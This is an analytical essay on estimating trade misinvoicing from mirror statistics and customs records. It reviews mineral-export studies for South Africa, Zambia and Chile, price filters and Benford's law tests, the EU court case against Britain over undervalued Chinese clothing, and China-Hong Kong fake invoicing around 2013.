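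The South African Chamber of Mines hired Eunomix Research to check UNCTAD's study. As Östensson reports, *A review of the UNCTAD study on trade misinvoicing* compared the trading partners' figures with the average of three South African sources and reduced the gap from $78.2bn to $9.8bn. Refining could explain part of the remaining gap. South Africa refines gold for other African producers and leaves it out of its own export figures, but importers probably record it as South African.

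The Chamber represents mining companies, and Eunomix Research described its first review as "non-peer reviewed". Its main point is easy to verify, however, because the revised edition of UNCTAD's *Trade Misinvoicing in Primary Commodities in Developing Countries* (2016), issued that December, includes the government's own figures. They are in 2014 dollars:

| Gold | 2000–2010 | 2011–2014 |
|---|---|---|
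| Imports that partners reported | $59.8bn | $56.9bn |
| South Africa's exports in Comtrade | $2.4bn | $32.1bn |
| South African government data, non-monetary | $2.8bn | $59.5bn |
| South African government data, monetary | $82.6bn | $3.5bn |

Over the whole period, South Africa's own data show gold exports of about $148bn, $32bn more than its partners reported receiving. The claim that nearly all the gold left unrecorded is therefore wrong. Some may still have been smuggled, because the two sets of figures don't agree from year to year. In 2013 and 2014 the partners reported $12.8bn more than South Africa did. South Africa's data also look doubtful in places. They show gold exports more than doubling in 2009, when the average gold price rose by only about a tenth.

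In its revised edition, UNCTAD no longer listed gold among the products with systematic under-invoicing, called the data "strikingly peculiar" and urged caution. But in its covering note, it also blamed some of the criticism on readers' "inadequate understanding of the key concepts". Global Financial Integrity made a clearer correction in its 2017 report, where it stopped using partner-by-partner comparisons for South Africa and Zambia. It said these were "of little practical use" because of how the two countries reported the destinations of their gold and copper.

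### Iron ore freight and missing platinum

Ndikumana found that South Africa under-invoiced its iron ore by $5.6bn with seven main partners from 2000 to 2010, then over-invoiced it by $1.3bn from 2011 to 2014. Freight could explain much of both results.

Iron ore is cheap and heavy, so shipping often costs far more than 10 percent of its value. Suppose a cargo is worth $100m in South Africa and costs $30m to ship to Japan. The importer honestly records $130m, but the formula adds only 10 percent to the export value for freight, giving $110m, so the other $20m is counted as under-invoicing. In 2011 South African exporters began including freight in their own figures. Both countries would then record $130m, but the formula still adds 10 percent, giving $143m, so $13m is counted as over-invoicing. Östensson thinks freight probably explains the whole gap with Japan, and the reporting change probably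 explains most or all of the later over-invoicing.

For silver and platinum, the gaps with the main partners in 2000 and 2002 were 97 and 98 percent of exports, but in most other years they were below 10 percent. The South African statistics that Eunomix collected show no collapse in exports in those two years, so the Comtrade figures were probably incomplete. South Africa also refines platinum from Zimbabwe, which could account for some of the smaller gaps.

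### Copper that never reaches Switzerland

Zambia recorded $28.9bn of copper exports to Switzerland between 1995 and 2014, just over half of its total copper exports, but Switzerland recorded no imports of Zambian copper. The misinvoicing formula treated the full amount as over-invoicing. It also added 10 percent for shipping, although the copper never reached Switzerland, so the estimate came to $31.8bn, more than the copper was worth.

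Swiss trading companies buy copper from Zambian mines and sell it abroad, mainly to China, a practice known as merchanting. Glencore, the most important of them, also had a mining subsidiary in Zambia called Mopani. The final buyer may still be unknown when the copper leaves the mine, so the exporter records Switzerland as the destination. The copper then travels directly to the buyer's country without passing through Swiss customs.

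Suppose a Swiss trader buys $100m of copper and sells it to a Chinese factory without a markup, and freight costs $10m. Zambia records an export of $100m to Switzerland, and China records an import of $110m from Zambia. The formula gives −$110m for Switzerland and +$110m for China, although nobody has misstated the price. Adding the two figures gives the correct answer of zero.

UNCTAD's revised edition made this problem worse by leaving Switzerland out of the totals. In the example, this omission would remove the −$110m and keep the +$110m. In the revised edition, Zambia appeared to have under-invoiced its copper by $14.5bn, which looks like capital flight. With Switzerland included, the same data show over-invoicing of $17.3bn.

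Merchanting doesn't explain all of this. If the importing countries had recorded all the "Swiss" copper as Zambian, their combined excess would have been about $31.8bn, but it was only $14.5bn. Some copper may have been in storage, or buyers may have recorded it as coming from a country along the route. Unrecorded imports are not evidence that Zambian exporters hid their earnings.

Östensson says the Zambian case can "safely be dismissed". That is fair for the $31.8bn, but Zambia could still be losing money on its copper. If a mine sold copper worth $100m to its Swiss parent for $90m, and the parent sold it to China for the full price, Zambia would lose tax on $10m of profit. UNCTAD's revised edition states that transfer pricing leaves no gap because both countries record the same price. That is true of a single sale, but merchanting involves two, so Zambia would record $90m and China $100m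 plus freight. The confusion over destinations would make this smaller gap very hard to find.

Investigators can find such gaps by examining one company. In the early 1980s the Swiss firm Alusuisse supplied its smelter in Iceland with alumina from affiliated mines in Australia. Iceland's government found that the smelter was paying far more than the Australian cost plus shipping could justify, and the company agreed to pay back taxes. Australia's tax authorities later demanded more tax too, arguing that the prices reported to them had been too low. Östensson knows of few cases in the mineral trade that are so clearly documented.

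The errors over gold and Zambian copper probably also affected an earlier estimate by the African Union's High-level Panel on illicit flows, which used the same database. The panel attributed $57.2bn of misinvoicing to precious metals between 2000 and 2010, with 97.6 percent of it in the Southern African Customs Union, which South Africa dominates. Zambia accounted for 65 percent of a further $12.2bn in copper. Östensson's conclusion that very little of the panel's total for minerals remains is slightly too strong. Even if all of the customs union's precious metals and all of Zambia's copper were errors, about a third of the total for precious metals, ores, copper, and iron and steel would be left.

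### Chile's missing copper

Chile appeared to over-invoice its copper exports to almost every major partner. Ndikumana suggested that differences in tax, trade or currency rules might explain the contrast with Zambia.

Östensson points instead to storage. The London Metal Exchange approves more than 600 warehouses worldwide, and copper stored there doesn't count as an import until it leaves. Chinese warehouses have also held large stocks, partly because owners used the metal as collateral for loans. Storage could easily produce a gap in one year, but it is a weaker explanation for a $44.4bn gap over 25 years, since most copper eventually leaves the warehouse.

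Östensson also mentions copper that passes through Singapore on its way to China. This can distort the figures for Singapore and China, but as long as China records the copper as Chilean, Chile's total across all partners is not distorted.

Freight may explain more of Chile's gap than either. Shipping refined copper costs little relative to its value. Suppose a tonne is worth $7,000 and costs $140 to ship. The importer correctly records $7,140, but the formula adds 10 percent for freight and insurance, which gives $7,700. The $560 difference is then counted as over-invoicing, equal to 8 percent of the export value. On exports of $400bn, the same error would produce $32bn of false over-invoicing. UNCTAD defends the 10 percent allowance by noting that freight and insurance added an average of 11 percent to South Africa's imports, but that average covers all imported goods and is a poor guide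 to the cost of shipping Chilean copper.

### South Africa's six minerals

The newest South African study, *Assessing Potential Trade Misinvoicing and Data Quality Issues in South African Exports* (Smuts and Steenkamp, 2026), avoids some of these mistakes. It compares records for chrome, coal, copper, iron ore, manganese and platinum from 2015 to 2024. It leaves out gold because South Africa still doesn't report gold exports in enough detail. To reduce the effect of re-exports, the main calculation compares South Africa's exports of each mineral with the combined imports of all its partners. The study allows 8 percent for freight and insurance.

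They found that partners' imports exceeded South Africa's exports by R490bn. In a second calculation they dropped every record in which the gap was larger than the export itself, since such gaps may be data errors. This gave R414bn. The two totals look reassuringly similar, but they come from different minerals:

| Mineral | Gap, all records | Gap, extreme records removed |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | R35bn | R59bn |
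| Coal | −R58bn | R48bn |
| Copper | −R5bn | R9bn |
| Iron ore | R17bn | R116bn |
| Manganese | R15bn | R50bn |
| Platinum | R485bn | R133bn |
| Total | R490bn | R414bn |

With all records included, platinum accounts for 99 percent of the gap. The other five minerals have a combined gap of less than R5bn on exports of about R2,600bn, or roughly 0.2 percent, so the two sides' figures for them agree closely.

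Most of the platinum gap comes from China. South Africa recorded platinum exports to China of $2.4bn over the decade. Smuts and Steenkamp give three different figures for what China recorded: $28.4bn in one table, "nearly US$25 billion" in the text, and yearly amounts in another table that add up to $132bn. The last figure can't be right, since South Africa exported only about $106bn of platinum in total. Even the $28.4bn probably includes metal that South Africa recorded as going elsewhere. Britain, Hong Kong and Switzerland together recorded about $12bn less than the formula expected, which could account for nearly half of China's excess.

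Removing the extreme records creates a different problem because it can separate gaps that offset each other. South Africa ships a lot of ore through Mozambique, which its exporters often name as the destination. For chrome, South Africa recorded $7.4bn of exports to Mozambique, which recorded imports of only about $7,700. China recorded about $10.7bn more in imports than the formula predicted, and Mozambique and Hong Kong together offset more than four-fifths of that excess. But the filter removes Mozambique, where the gap exceeds 100 percent, and can keep China, where it is 90 percent over the decade. This is the same mistake as leaving Switzerland out of Zambia's total. Smuts and Steenkamp acknowledge the problem, but it still undermines the R414bn estimate as a measure of fraud.

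They also tested whether currency conversion could explain the gaps by comparing Comtrade with South Africa's customs data. The two differed by no more than 3 percent in any year except 2015, when Comtrade's figure was about 11 percent higher. They ruled out shipping delays by arguing that goods arriving late from the previous year roughly offset those that arrive the next year.

The researchers did not trace re-exports from one country to the next, which they considered beyond the scope of the study. In their summary for Business Day, however, they say that re-exports through countries such as Mozambique or Hong Kong can't explain the gaps. The summary also gives the gap as 13 to 20 percent of exports after freight, but the paper gives it as about 12 percent after freight and 20 percent before.

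Several other causes remain untested because the study had no actual freight costs for each mineral, no records of single shipments, and no way to separate South African platinum from foreign platinum refined in South Africa. The study compared South Africa with Australia, Brazil and Chile and found similar or larger gaps for some products, including Brazilian coal and Chilean iron ore. This suggests that at least part of the problem lies in trade statistics generally.

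Smuts and Steenkamp estimate that the gaps could represent R30bn to R50bn in unpaid mineral royalties over the decade, and infer that better monitoring would pay for itself. They apply the maximum royalty rate of 7 percent to every apparent case of under-invoicing, without subtracting apparent over-invoicing in other years. Their estimate is therefore closer to an upper limit for royalties on these six minerals than to a likely loss.

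### The spread of South African estimates

South Africa's gap of R414bn is $27bn at about R15 to the dollar, the average for 2013 to 2022. Global Financial Integrity's latest figure for the country, which Endale gives as $478bn for the same period, is nearly 18 times larger.

Other estimates fall between them. Curson, in *How ‘misinvoicing’ gets R300bn out of SA annually*, reports an earlier Global Financial Integrity average of $19.9bn a year. UNCTAD's *Partner Country Method* (2021) cites two Global Financial Integrity figures for 2015, which differ because one uses IMF trade data and the other Comtrade. Corruption Watch (2026) quotes a deputy minister's estimate of what South Africa loses to several kinds of abuse combined.

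| Source | Period | Amount per year | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Financial Integrity | 2013–2022 | $48bn | Value gaps |
| Global Financial Integrity | 2008–2017 | $19.9bn | Value gaps with 36 advanced economies |
| Global Financial Integrity, IMF data | 2015 | $10.2bn | Illicit outflows |
| Global Financial Integrity, Comtrade data | 2015 | $5.9bn | Illicit outflows |
| Smuts and Steenkamp | 2015–2024 | About $3bn | Net export gap in six minerals |
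| Deputy minister | Stated in 2025 | $3.5bn–5bn | Losses from tax abuse, misinvoicing, illegal transfers and profit-shifting |

Much of this spread comes from differences in what each source counts. The $48bn is the sum of gaps in both directions for all kinds of goods, while Smuts and Steenkamp let opposite gaps cancel out and cover less than a third of exports. But the definitions don't explain everything. The two figures for 2015 come from one organisation and cover the same country, yet one is 70 percent higher than the other. Global Financial Integrity (2018) also put lost *revenue* from misinvoicing at $7.4bn a year for 2010 to 2014, well above the minister's figure for all kinds of abuse.

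None of these figures can serve as an estimate of how much South African traders misinvoice. The OECD's *Assessing Tax Compliance and Illicit Financial Flows in South Africa* warns that estimates based on macroeconomic statistics risk mistaking measurement errors for illicit flows, and uses data on foreign financial accounts instead. Smuts and Steenkamp recommend that future studies match individual transactions across countries, which would show whether the two customs services recorded different prices for the same cargo.

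## Transaction records: unusual prices and inspected shipments

Customs services record the price, weight, product code and importer of every declared shipment, details that Smuts and Steenkamp lacked. Matching a shipment's export declaration to its import declaration requires files from both countries, which researchers can rarely get. But Nitsch notes that one country's files are enough to look for prices that seem wrong. A researcher can compare each shipment's price with those of other shipments of the same product, or with a reference price from outside the customs records.

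### The price filter

In the 1990s the finance scholars Simon Pak and John Zdanowicz began applying a test now called the price filter to American customs records. They took all the shipments under one product code and divided each declared value by the quantity to get a unit value. They treated the middle half of these unit values, from the lower quartile to the upper, as normal. For each shipment outside this range, they calculated the suspect amount by multiplying the quantity by the difference between its unit value and the nearest quartile.

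Suppose ten importers each bring in 1,000 pairs of leather shoes under the same code. In order of declared price, from lowest to highest, the third shipment is at $20 a pair and the eighth is at $25. These two prices are the limits of the band.

| Shipment | Declared price | True price | Amount flagged | Amount misstated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6 | $6 | $14,000 | 0 |
| 2 | $12 | $24 | $8,000 | $12,000 |
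| 3 | $20 | $20 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | $21 | $30 | 0 | $9,000 |
| 5 | $22 | $22 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | $23 | $23 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | $24 | $20 | 0 | $4,000 |
| 8 | $25 | $25 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | $30 | $25 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 10 | $60 | $60 | $35,000 | 0 |
| Total | | | $62,000 | $30,000 |

The filter flags $62,000, but $49,000 of that comes from two honest importers, one of plain sandals and one of designer boots. It catches only $13,000 of the $30,000 that importers misstated. It would flag some shipments even if all ten importers were honest, because some prices lie outside the middle half unless most are identical.

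Differences in quality within a product category are hard to avoid. Tax Justice Network's *Trade estimates*, a review of these methods, cites Nitsch's observation that around half of all categories are catch-alls with the word "other" in their names. Pak and Zdanowicz defended the band by noting that American tax rules use the same range to judge transfer prices. But those rules apply it to transactions chosen because they are comparable, while a single customs code can cover both sandals and designer boots.

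The filter is also unreliable when there are few shipments. If the designer boots had arrived a year later, the band would run from $16 to $24.50. The filter would then flag $4,000 of the second shipment instead of $8,000, although nothing about that shipment had changed.

Even with millions of records, the estimate depends heavily on which trades are used to set the normal price range. In a 2005 study, de Boyrie, Pak and Zdanowicz estimated how much capital left Russia through abnormally priced trade with the United States. Their figure for 1999 was $0.6bn when they based the normal range on American trade with Russia alone, and $5bn when they based it on American trade with the whole world. Russian exports that were simply cheaper than other countries' would inflate the second figure, while the first would miss any fraud that most traders with Russia were committing. The three researchers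 said that the filter identifies only potentially abnormal trades, which investigators could then audit. Tax Justice Network likewise advises against using it to estimate totals.

A trader who knows about the filter can easily avoid it. The fourth and seventh importers both lied and stayed inside the band. An importer can also falsify the quantity along with the value. If it brings in 1,000 pairs worth $24 each and declares 500 pairs for $12,000, the unit value is still $24, but half the goods are missing from the record. An analyst who saw only the declaration would miss this, though an officer who counted the boxes would notice it at once.

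### Prices from outside the customs records

If most traders in a market cheat, their false prices set the range that the price filter treats as normal, and an honest trader looks abnormal. Comparing declared prices with an outside price avoids this problem. Hong, Pak and Pak did this in a 2014 study of bananas that the United States imported from Latin America and the Caribbean. Compared with market prices reported by UNCTAD, the declared values were too low by an average of 54 percent between 2000 and 2009. When they applied the price filter and mirror statistics to the same trade, they found little sign of mispricing.

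The Tax Justice Network suggests that the usual methods may therefore miss illicit trade. That is possible, but a market price can include freight and handling that the customs value leaves out. Bananas are cheap and bulky and travel in refrigerated ships, so these costs could explain part of the gap. Large fruit companies also sell to their own subsidiaries, and in this comparison a low transfer price would look the same as a false invoice.

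Chalendard, Raballand and Rakotoarisoa had access to Madagascar's confidential customs files, so they could identify particular frauds more closely. They compared trade records, and also compared unit values with world prices. Rice and fertiliser, two of the products whose tax-free codes importers were misusing, had declared prices far above world prices.

Suppose fertiliser costs $400 a tonne, and an importer declares five tonnes of clothing, worth $50,000, as fertiliser. If the importer states the true value, customs records fertiliser at $10,000 a tonne, and a price filter would count the shipment as an over-invoiced import. The importer has little reason to understate the value, because fertiliser is tax-free and stating the true value lets it pay the supplier openly through a bank.

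The estimated loss for 2014 was almost $100m. The part not caused by false codes came from undervaluation, most often of clothing and telephones. Tax Justice Network measures the study's figure of 30 percent against the revenue that customs collected, which would make the loss about 23 percent of what importers owed. Nitsch describes the figure as a reduction in revenue, which would make the loss larger. The figure is an estimate from records, not a count of frauds that officers confirmed. The study also gave the customs service a list of products and importers to inspect.

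### Chinese clothing and shoes in Britain

Reference prices became evidence in a court dispute between the European Commission and Britain. The European Union abolished its quotas on Chinese textiles in 2005. Two years later its anti-fraud office, OLAF, warned member states that shell companies were importing clothing and shoes from China at extremely low declared values. In most of the cases it examined, the declared value was well below $0.50 a kilogram, while raw cotton alone cost more than $1.

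OLAF and the Commission's Joint Research Centre calculated a price threshold for each of 495 product codes. They took the prices per kilogram at which each member state had imported the product from China over 48 months, removed unusually high and low values, and averaged the countries' prices to get a "cleaned average price". The threshold, called the "lowest acceptable price", was half of that average.

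The average gave every country equal weight, however much it imported, which limited how far a country with a lot of fraud could lower it. Suppose nine countries pay an average of €10 a kilogram and the tenth, which handles half the trade, records €1. Weighting by trade gives an average of €5.50, but weighting the countries equally gives €9.10.

Customs officers used the lowest acceptable price to decide which shipments to check. They could then examine the goods, take samples and demand a financial guarantee before releasing them. Despite its name, the price was not a minimum customs value, which EU law forbids.

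OLAF repeatedly urged Britain to use these thresholds. The British customs authority, HMRC, replied that this would be "counterproductive and disproportionate" given the volume of imports. OLAF found that the fraud moved to Britain as other countries adopted the thresholds. By 2016, importers were declaring values below the lowest acceptable price for more than half of the Chinese clothing and shoes entering Britain, and Britain accounted for about 80 percent of the EU's losses.

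Britain did apply the thresholds for one month in 2014, and then sent 24 traders demands for unpaid duty. But it had calculated the duty from the cleaned average prices, which OLAF had intended only for finding suspicious shipments. In 2015 it cancelled the demands instead of correcting them. Britain later said it could not have recovered the money anyway, because the debtors had disappeared or become insolvent.

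### What the Court accepted as proof

Member states collect customs duty for the EU and pass most of it on, so the Commission sued Britain for the missing money. In case C-213/19, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Britain had broken EU law by failing to apply effective customs controls (summarised in *The United Kingdom has failed to fulfil its obligations*, 2022). It also found that Britain had withheld information the Commission needed to calculate the loss.

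The Commission claimed €2.68bn for the period from November 2011 to October 2017. Britain put its liability at no more than £124m, or about €145m. The two sides largely agreed on which shipments were suspicious but disagreed about what the goods were worth. For 2015 to 2017, selecting shipments by Britain's method would have cut the claim by less than 5 percent.

Suppose the cleaned average price is €10 a kilogram, so the threshold is €5, and an importer declares 10,000 kg at €0.50. The Commission assumed such goods were worth the full €10, so with a duty of 12 percent, the importer has evaded €11,400. Britain used only prices declared on its own imports. For each product, it looked for the point where a cluster of very low prices ended and more usual prices began, and assumed the goods were worth that much. If that point is €2, the importer has evaded €1,800.

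The Commission's method treats similar shipments very differently near the threshold. No more duty is due on goods declared at €5.00, but duty on another €5.10 is due on goods declared at €4.90. This probably made little difference to the total, because about 70 percent of the suspicious goods by volume were declared at no more than a tenth of the average price.

The Court of Justice of the European Union approved the Commission's method for 2015 to 2017. Britain had released the goods without proper checks, so nobody could establish their true value directly. The Court therefore allowed a statistical estimate, provided that it was "sufficiently precise and reliable" and did not clearly overstate the loss. Britain argued that criminals had mostly imported poor-quality goods, and it produced a report on 94 sample items. The Court replied that Britain had not shown the samples were representative,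 and let the Commission assume average quality. It added that the average price already included Britain's very low declared values, which reduced the estimate.

But the Court did not accept the Commission's figures. Britain had pointed out that some well-known high-street retailers declared 11.2 percent of their legitimate imports, by volume, below the thresholds. The Court therefore told the Commission to count only goods that both sides' methods treated as undervalued. It also required the Commission to deduct duty that Britain was still trying to collect.

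The Court rejected the Commission's entire €1.0bn figure for November 2011 to November 2014. That figure covered all suspicious imports, but the Commission's legal argument for those years covered only the demands that Britain had cancelled, worth £193m. Britain still owed the EU's share of those demands. The Court left the Commission to recalculate the loss.

The case leaves little doubt that importers undervalued goods on a very large scale. The evidence includes the traders' behaviour as well as the declared prices. When HMRC challenged two importers' declarations in October 2016, both stopped trading immediately, which honest firms would have little reason to do. The size of the loss is less certain because the estimate assumes the goods were of average quality. That assumption was fair, since the government had not inspected them, but it does not establish what they were worth. If the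 goods in the example were really worth €5 a kilogram, the importer evaded €5,400, less than half of the Commission's figure.

### First digits

Another test needs no reference price, only the digits in a trader's own declarations. In many collections of honest numbers that range from small to very large, more numbers begin with 1 than with any other digit. Benford's law gives the expected share that begin with the digit *d* as

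log₁₀((*d* + 1)/*d*).

About 30 percent of the values should begin with 1 and fewer than 5 percent with 9. Roughly speaking, this is because a value of 1,000 has to double before its first digit changes, while a value of 9,000 has to grow by only a ninth.

Suppose a trader files 200 declarations. Under Benford's law, about 60 of the declared values should begin with 1 and about 9 with 9. If the trader invents the values and uses each first digit equally often, about 22 will begin with each. To test whether the values fit the law, statisticians square the difference between the actual and expected count for each digit, divide it by the expected count and add up the results. For the invented values, the sum is about 80. If the values followed the law, the sum would exceed 20 only about 1% of the time.

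In *Robust inference under Benford's law*, Barabesi, Cerioli and two colleagues (2025) apply the law to EU customs data. Two of the four work at the Joint Research Centre, which helped build OLAF's thresholds. They warn that honest traders' declared values follow the law only under certain conditions. As a rule of thumb, the number of different goods should be at least a fifth of the number of transactions. A firm that imports full containers of one model of shoe will declare nearly the same value every time, so its digits won't follow the law even if every invoice is true.

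The test can expose invented numbers, but it also misses one of the simplest frauds, declaring a constant fraction of each true value. If a trader's true values follow Benford's law and it declares exactly 80 percent of each, the declared values follow the law too, because multiplying every value by the same number preserves the pattern.

A trader who knows about the test could also choose first digits that pass it and make up the rest, so Barabesi and colleagues designed tests of the later digits. In values that follow the law, for example, the second digit is between 0 and 4 about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent when someone picks digits evenly.

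They simulated such traders with 500 declarations each. The ordinary first-digit test caught about 1 percent of them, no better than its false-alarm rate. One of the new combined tests caught about 55 percent when the later digits came from evenly spread numbers. In other simulations it caught from 8 percent to almost 100 percent, depending on how the trader had made up the digits.

They then tested two real traders whom investigators in an EU country had considered suspicious. Operator A had 290 distinct values, and their first digits fitted the law well. But the later digits departed from it so much that, by one of the new tests, a trader whose values followed the law would show such a large departure less than once in 10,000 times. Operator B had 2,298 distinct values, and their first digits also fitted, but the corresponding probability from the combined tests was about 3 or 4 in 1,000.

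The result for Operator B is weaker evidence than these odds suggest. Operator B traded only about 115 kinds of goods, and the rule of thumb calls for about 460, so there was little reason to expect its records to follow the law. The researchers find it puzzling that its first digits followed it anyway, as they would if someone had chosen them carefully. They do not claim to have proved fraud by either trader, since legitimate business reasons can also affect the digits, and they leave the investigation to the authorities. Economists studying a tax change in Turkey avoided part of this difficulty by comparing import records from before and after the change.

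Some suspicious patterns are easier to interpret. When Barabesi and colleagues wrote, the EU charged no duty on consignments worth up to €150. An unusually large number of declarations just below that amount would suggest that traders were setting values to avoid duty.

### Matched records and motives

Unlike a national total, individual records can show that one importer's prices are low while its competitors' are normal. They also allow better comparisons. Davies, Martin, Parenti and Toubal used French data for 1999 to compare the prices that firms charged their own affiliates with estimates of what unrelated buyers would have paid. Tax Justice Network reports that exports by 450 firms to ten tax havens accounted for most of the mispricing found in the study.

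This is a better benchmark than the middle half of all firms' prices because it does not flag a firm just for selling expensive goods. But it measures transfer pricing, and it works only if the records show which buyers belong to the seller's group. An exporter that secretly owns its foreign customer would appear to be selling to an unrelated buyer.

Barabesi and colleagues argue that it is difficult to train a computer to recognise fraud from past cases. Customs services inspect only a small minority of shipments, so many declarations with no recorded violation may also be false, and they cannot identify the honest ones just by collecting more records. Courts also sometimes confirm a fraud only after traders have changed their methods.

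Comparing the export and import declarations for the same shipment would often settle whether a price was false, and according to Nitsch it may also reveal the likely reason for a difference between them. Even governments struggle to get both declarations. Chinese customs joined the European operation in 2014 so that investigators could check import values against Chinese export declarations, but Britain later complained that very little of the Chinese data was usable.

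Even proof of a false price does not establish why the trader lied. In 2016, 87 percent of the low-value clothing and shoes entering Britain came in under a procedure that lets importers pay duty on arrival and value-added tax later, in the country of destination. OLAF concluded that substantial tax fraud also occurred in the destination countries, particularly Germany, Spain, France and Italy. The importers may have cared more about avoiding that tax than about avoiding the duty.

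De Boyrie, Pak and Zdanowicz used statistical models to attribute Russia's abnormal prices to money laundering and tax evasion. Such models relate total flows to economic conditions, so investigators can't use them to identify the purpose of a particular invoice. To find out whether an importer was evading tax, laundering money or bringing home savings from abroad, they would also need its tax returns and would have to trace how it paid the undeclared part of the price.

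## Policy changes: what happens to invoices when controls and duties change

A change in the rules can help to identify why traders misstate their invoices. Honest recording errors should not become more common in the month when a government raises a duty or investors lose confidence in its currency. If the gap between the two countries' records of the same trade jumps that month, in the direction that has just become more profitable, false invoices are the most likely cause.

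The test is stronger if the change doesn't apply to some goods. Suppose two groups of goods each show a gap of 5 percent of trade. The government raises the duty on the first group, and its gap grows to 12 percent, while the second group's gap grows to 6 percent. Whatever added one percentage point to the second group's gap probably added one to the first group's as well, so a researcher would attribute the other six points to the duty. The original 5 percent gap, which is the main source of problems in the global totals, drops out of the calculation. The estimate can still be wrong if something else affected only the first group at the same time.

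### Money into China, 2012–13

China restricts the movement of capital in both directions. Hong Kong does not, and it keeps its own record of trade with the mainland.

In 2012 and early 2013, moving money into China was profitable. Interest rates there were well above American ones, and investors expected the renminbi, China's currency, to rise against the dollar. Iris Day explains in *Assessing China's Merchandise Trade Data Using Mirror Statistics* (2015), an article for Australia's central bank, that the controls limited speculative purchases of renminbi but let exporters freely convert their dollar earnings. An exporter that declared $3m for $1m of electronics could therefore bring in an extra $2m.

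The records of the two customs services drifted apart and then split. ForexLive (2014) and Treasury & Risk's *Jump in Fake Invoicing in China* (2016) give Bloomberg's calculations of how much China recorded in exports to Hong Kong for every dollar of imports that Hong Kong recorded from China:

| Period | Chinese exports per $1 of Hong Kong imports |
|---|---|
| 2009 | $1.03 |
| 2010 | $1.10 |
| 2011 | $1.23 |
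| March 2013 | $2.35 |
| June 2014 | $1.31 |
| December 2015 | $1.94 |

Hong Kong's statistics office told Bloomberg, as reported by IBTimes UK, that the two sets of figures can't be compared directly because its methods and its law on trade declarations are different. Those differences could explain a steady gap, but it is hard to see how they could explain one that varied this much. China's figure was 3 percent higher in 2009, 135 percent higher in March 2013 and 31 percent higher in June 2014.

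Estimates of the amount vary, though less than the global totals do. Global Financial Integrity put the inflow through over-invoiced exports at $101bn in 2012 and $54bn in the first quarter of 2013. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Leak in China's Controls From Hong Kong Imports Is Still Small* uses the growth in China's recorded exports to Hong Kong, which were almost $50bn higher in the first quarter of 2013 than a year earlier. That implies inflows of close to $200bn a year. This method counts any real growth in trade as fraud, but it leaves out whatever traders were already falsifying in early 2012. *China's trade surplus figures 'over-inflated'* (Li, 2013) reports that Lu Ting, an economist at Bank of America Merrill Lynch, thought false trade accounted for nine-tenths of China's reported trade surplus for January to April 2013. He put the true surplus at about $6bn instead of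 $61bn.

The authorities confirmed far less. Early in the investigation they had found 1,076 false export reports by 112 companies, worth about $2.5bn. Shanghai Daily's *SAFE to eye closely flow of trade funds* reported that a customs spokesman conceded that false declarations existed but called them "definitely not mainstream". He may have been right that few traders were involved, since a few firms with large invoices could produce most of the gap.

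### Goods that went to Hong Kong and came back

Some of this trade involved real goods making pointless journeys. A trading-company source quoted in ChinaFile's *Trading Companies and the Business of Illusion* said that one-day trips in and out of Shenzhen's bonded areas, special customs zones beside Hong Kong, had become a common way to fake trade. *Currency Carry Trade by Trucks* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes how such a trip makes money.

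A company in Hong Kong borrows $1m for three months at an annual rate of 1.2 percent, telling its bank that it needs to pay for imports. It sends the money to a partner in China, which trucks a load of computer chips to Hong Kong. The Chinese firm changes the dollars into 6.5m yuan and invests them at 5 percent a year, so after three months it has 6.58m yuan. If the exchange rate has moved from 6.5 to 6.4 yuan per dollar, that is worth $1.028m. The firm then buys the chips back for $1.003m, which repays the loan with interest, and the partners have made $25,000 without investing any of their own money.

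Most of the profit in this example comes from the renminbi's rise. If the exchange rate had stayed at 6.5, the partners would have made about $9,500, and if the renminbi had fallen by just 1 percent, they would have lost money. Expectations about the exchange rate should therefore strongly affect how many trucks make the trip.

From 2002 to 2017, about 8 percent of China's recorded imports were Chinese goods coming back, which made China the fifth-largest source of its own imports. Tax rules explain part of this. To test whether interest and currency gains also contribute, Liu, Tang and colleagues compared goods that cost little to truck relative to their value, such as chips, with goods that cost more. When the return on moving money into China rose, imports of returning goods rose more for products with a high value per kilogram. The pattern was stronger among state-owned firms than among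 private or foreign ones, so state ownership did not make the controls more effective.

They also had to rule out that trade was driving the returns, so they used only the part of the return predicted by how fast China's money supply was growing compared with America's, which traders don't control. Money growth could also affect trade directly by making Chinese buyers richer, but there is no obvious reason for it to favour light goods over heavy ones on the way back from Hong Kong.

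This scheme can work without anyone misstating a price. If both customs services record the chips at $1m, there is no value gap, even though the shipment's only purpose was to move money. But some firms seem to have inflated their prices too. When the return was higher, Chinese import records also exceeded Hong Kong's export records by more, particularly for products without a standard price.

### The crackdown of May 2013

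China's currency regulator issued new rules, Circular No. 20, in May 2013. According to China Briefing's *China Strengthens Supervision on Foreign Exchange Capital Inflows*, the regulator would give any firm whose payments did not match its shipments a warning and ten working days to explain. If the firm failed to explain, the regulator moved it to "Class B", where it could convert export earnings from certain kinds of trade only after paying for the matching purchases. To return to Class A, it had to keep its figures within the normal range for three consecutive months. The circular also required banks with large foreign-currency loans to hold more foreign currency. That December, a further notice required banks to verify the trade behind their loans.

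The gap fell from a peak of $27.8bn in March 2013 (Euromoney, *China trade finance*) to $6.3bn in June (The Corporate Treasurer, *China's "fake exports" plummet since trade invoicing clamp down*, 2013). The regulator, the State Administration of Foreign Exchange (2013), said in a question-and-answer statement that the new measures had contained the false trading. Between January and April, banks bought an average of $32.1bn a month more foreign currency than they sold. By June they were selling slightly more than they bought.

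The same statement gives several other reasons for the fall. In May the Federal Reserve signalled that it would reduce its support for the American economy, and money began to leave emerging markets. Investors no longer expected the renminbi to rise as much, and dollars became more expensive offshore than in China, so buying them on the mainland was profitable. Faking exports therefore became less rewarding in the same weeks that the penalty for it increased. The collapse of the gap is good evidence that much of it came from faked exports, because honest recording errors would not have responded to either change, but it does not show how much of the fall was due to the regulator.

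Firms did not give up the method. In September 2014 the regulator announced that it had found $10bn of falsified trade finance.

### Money out of China, 2015–16

By 2015 it had become more profitable to move money out of China than into it. Growth was slowing, the stock market crashed that summer, and in August the government devalued the renminbi. Savers now wanted dollars, and over-invoiced imports were a way to get them.

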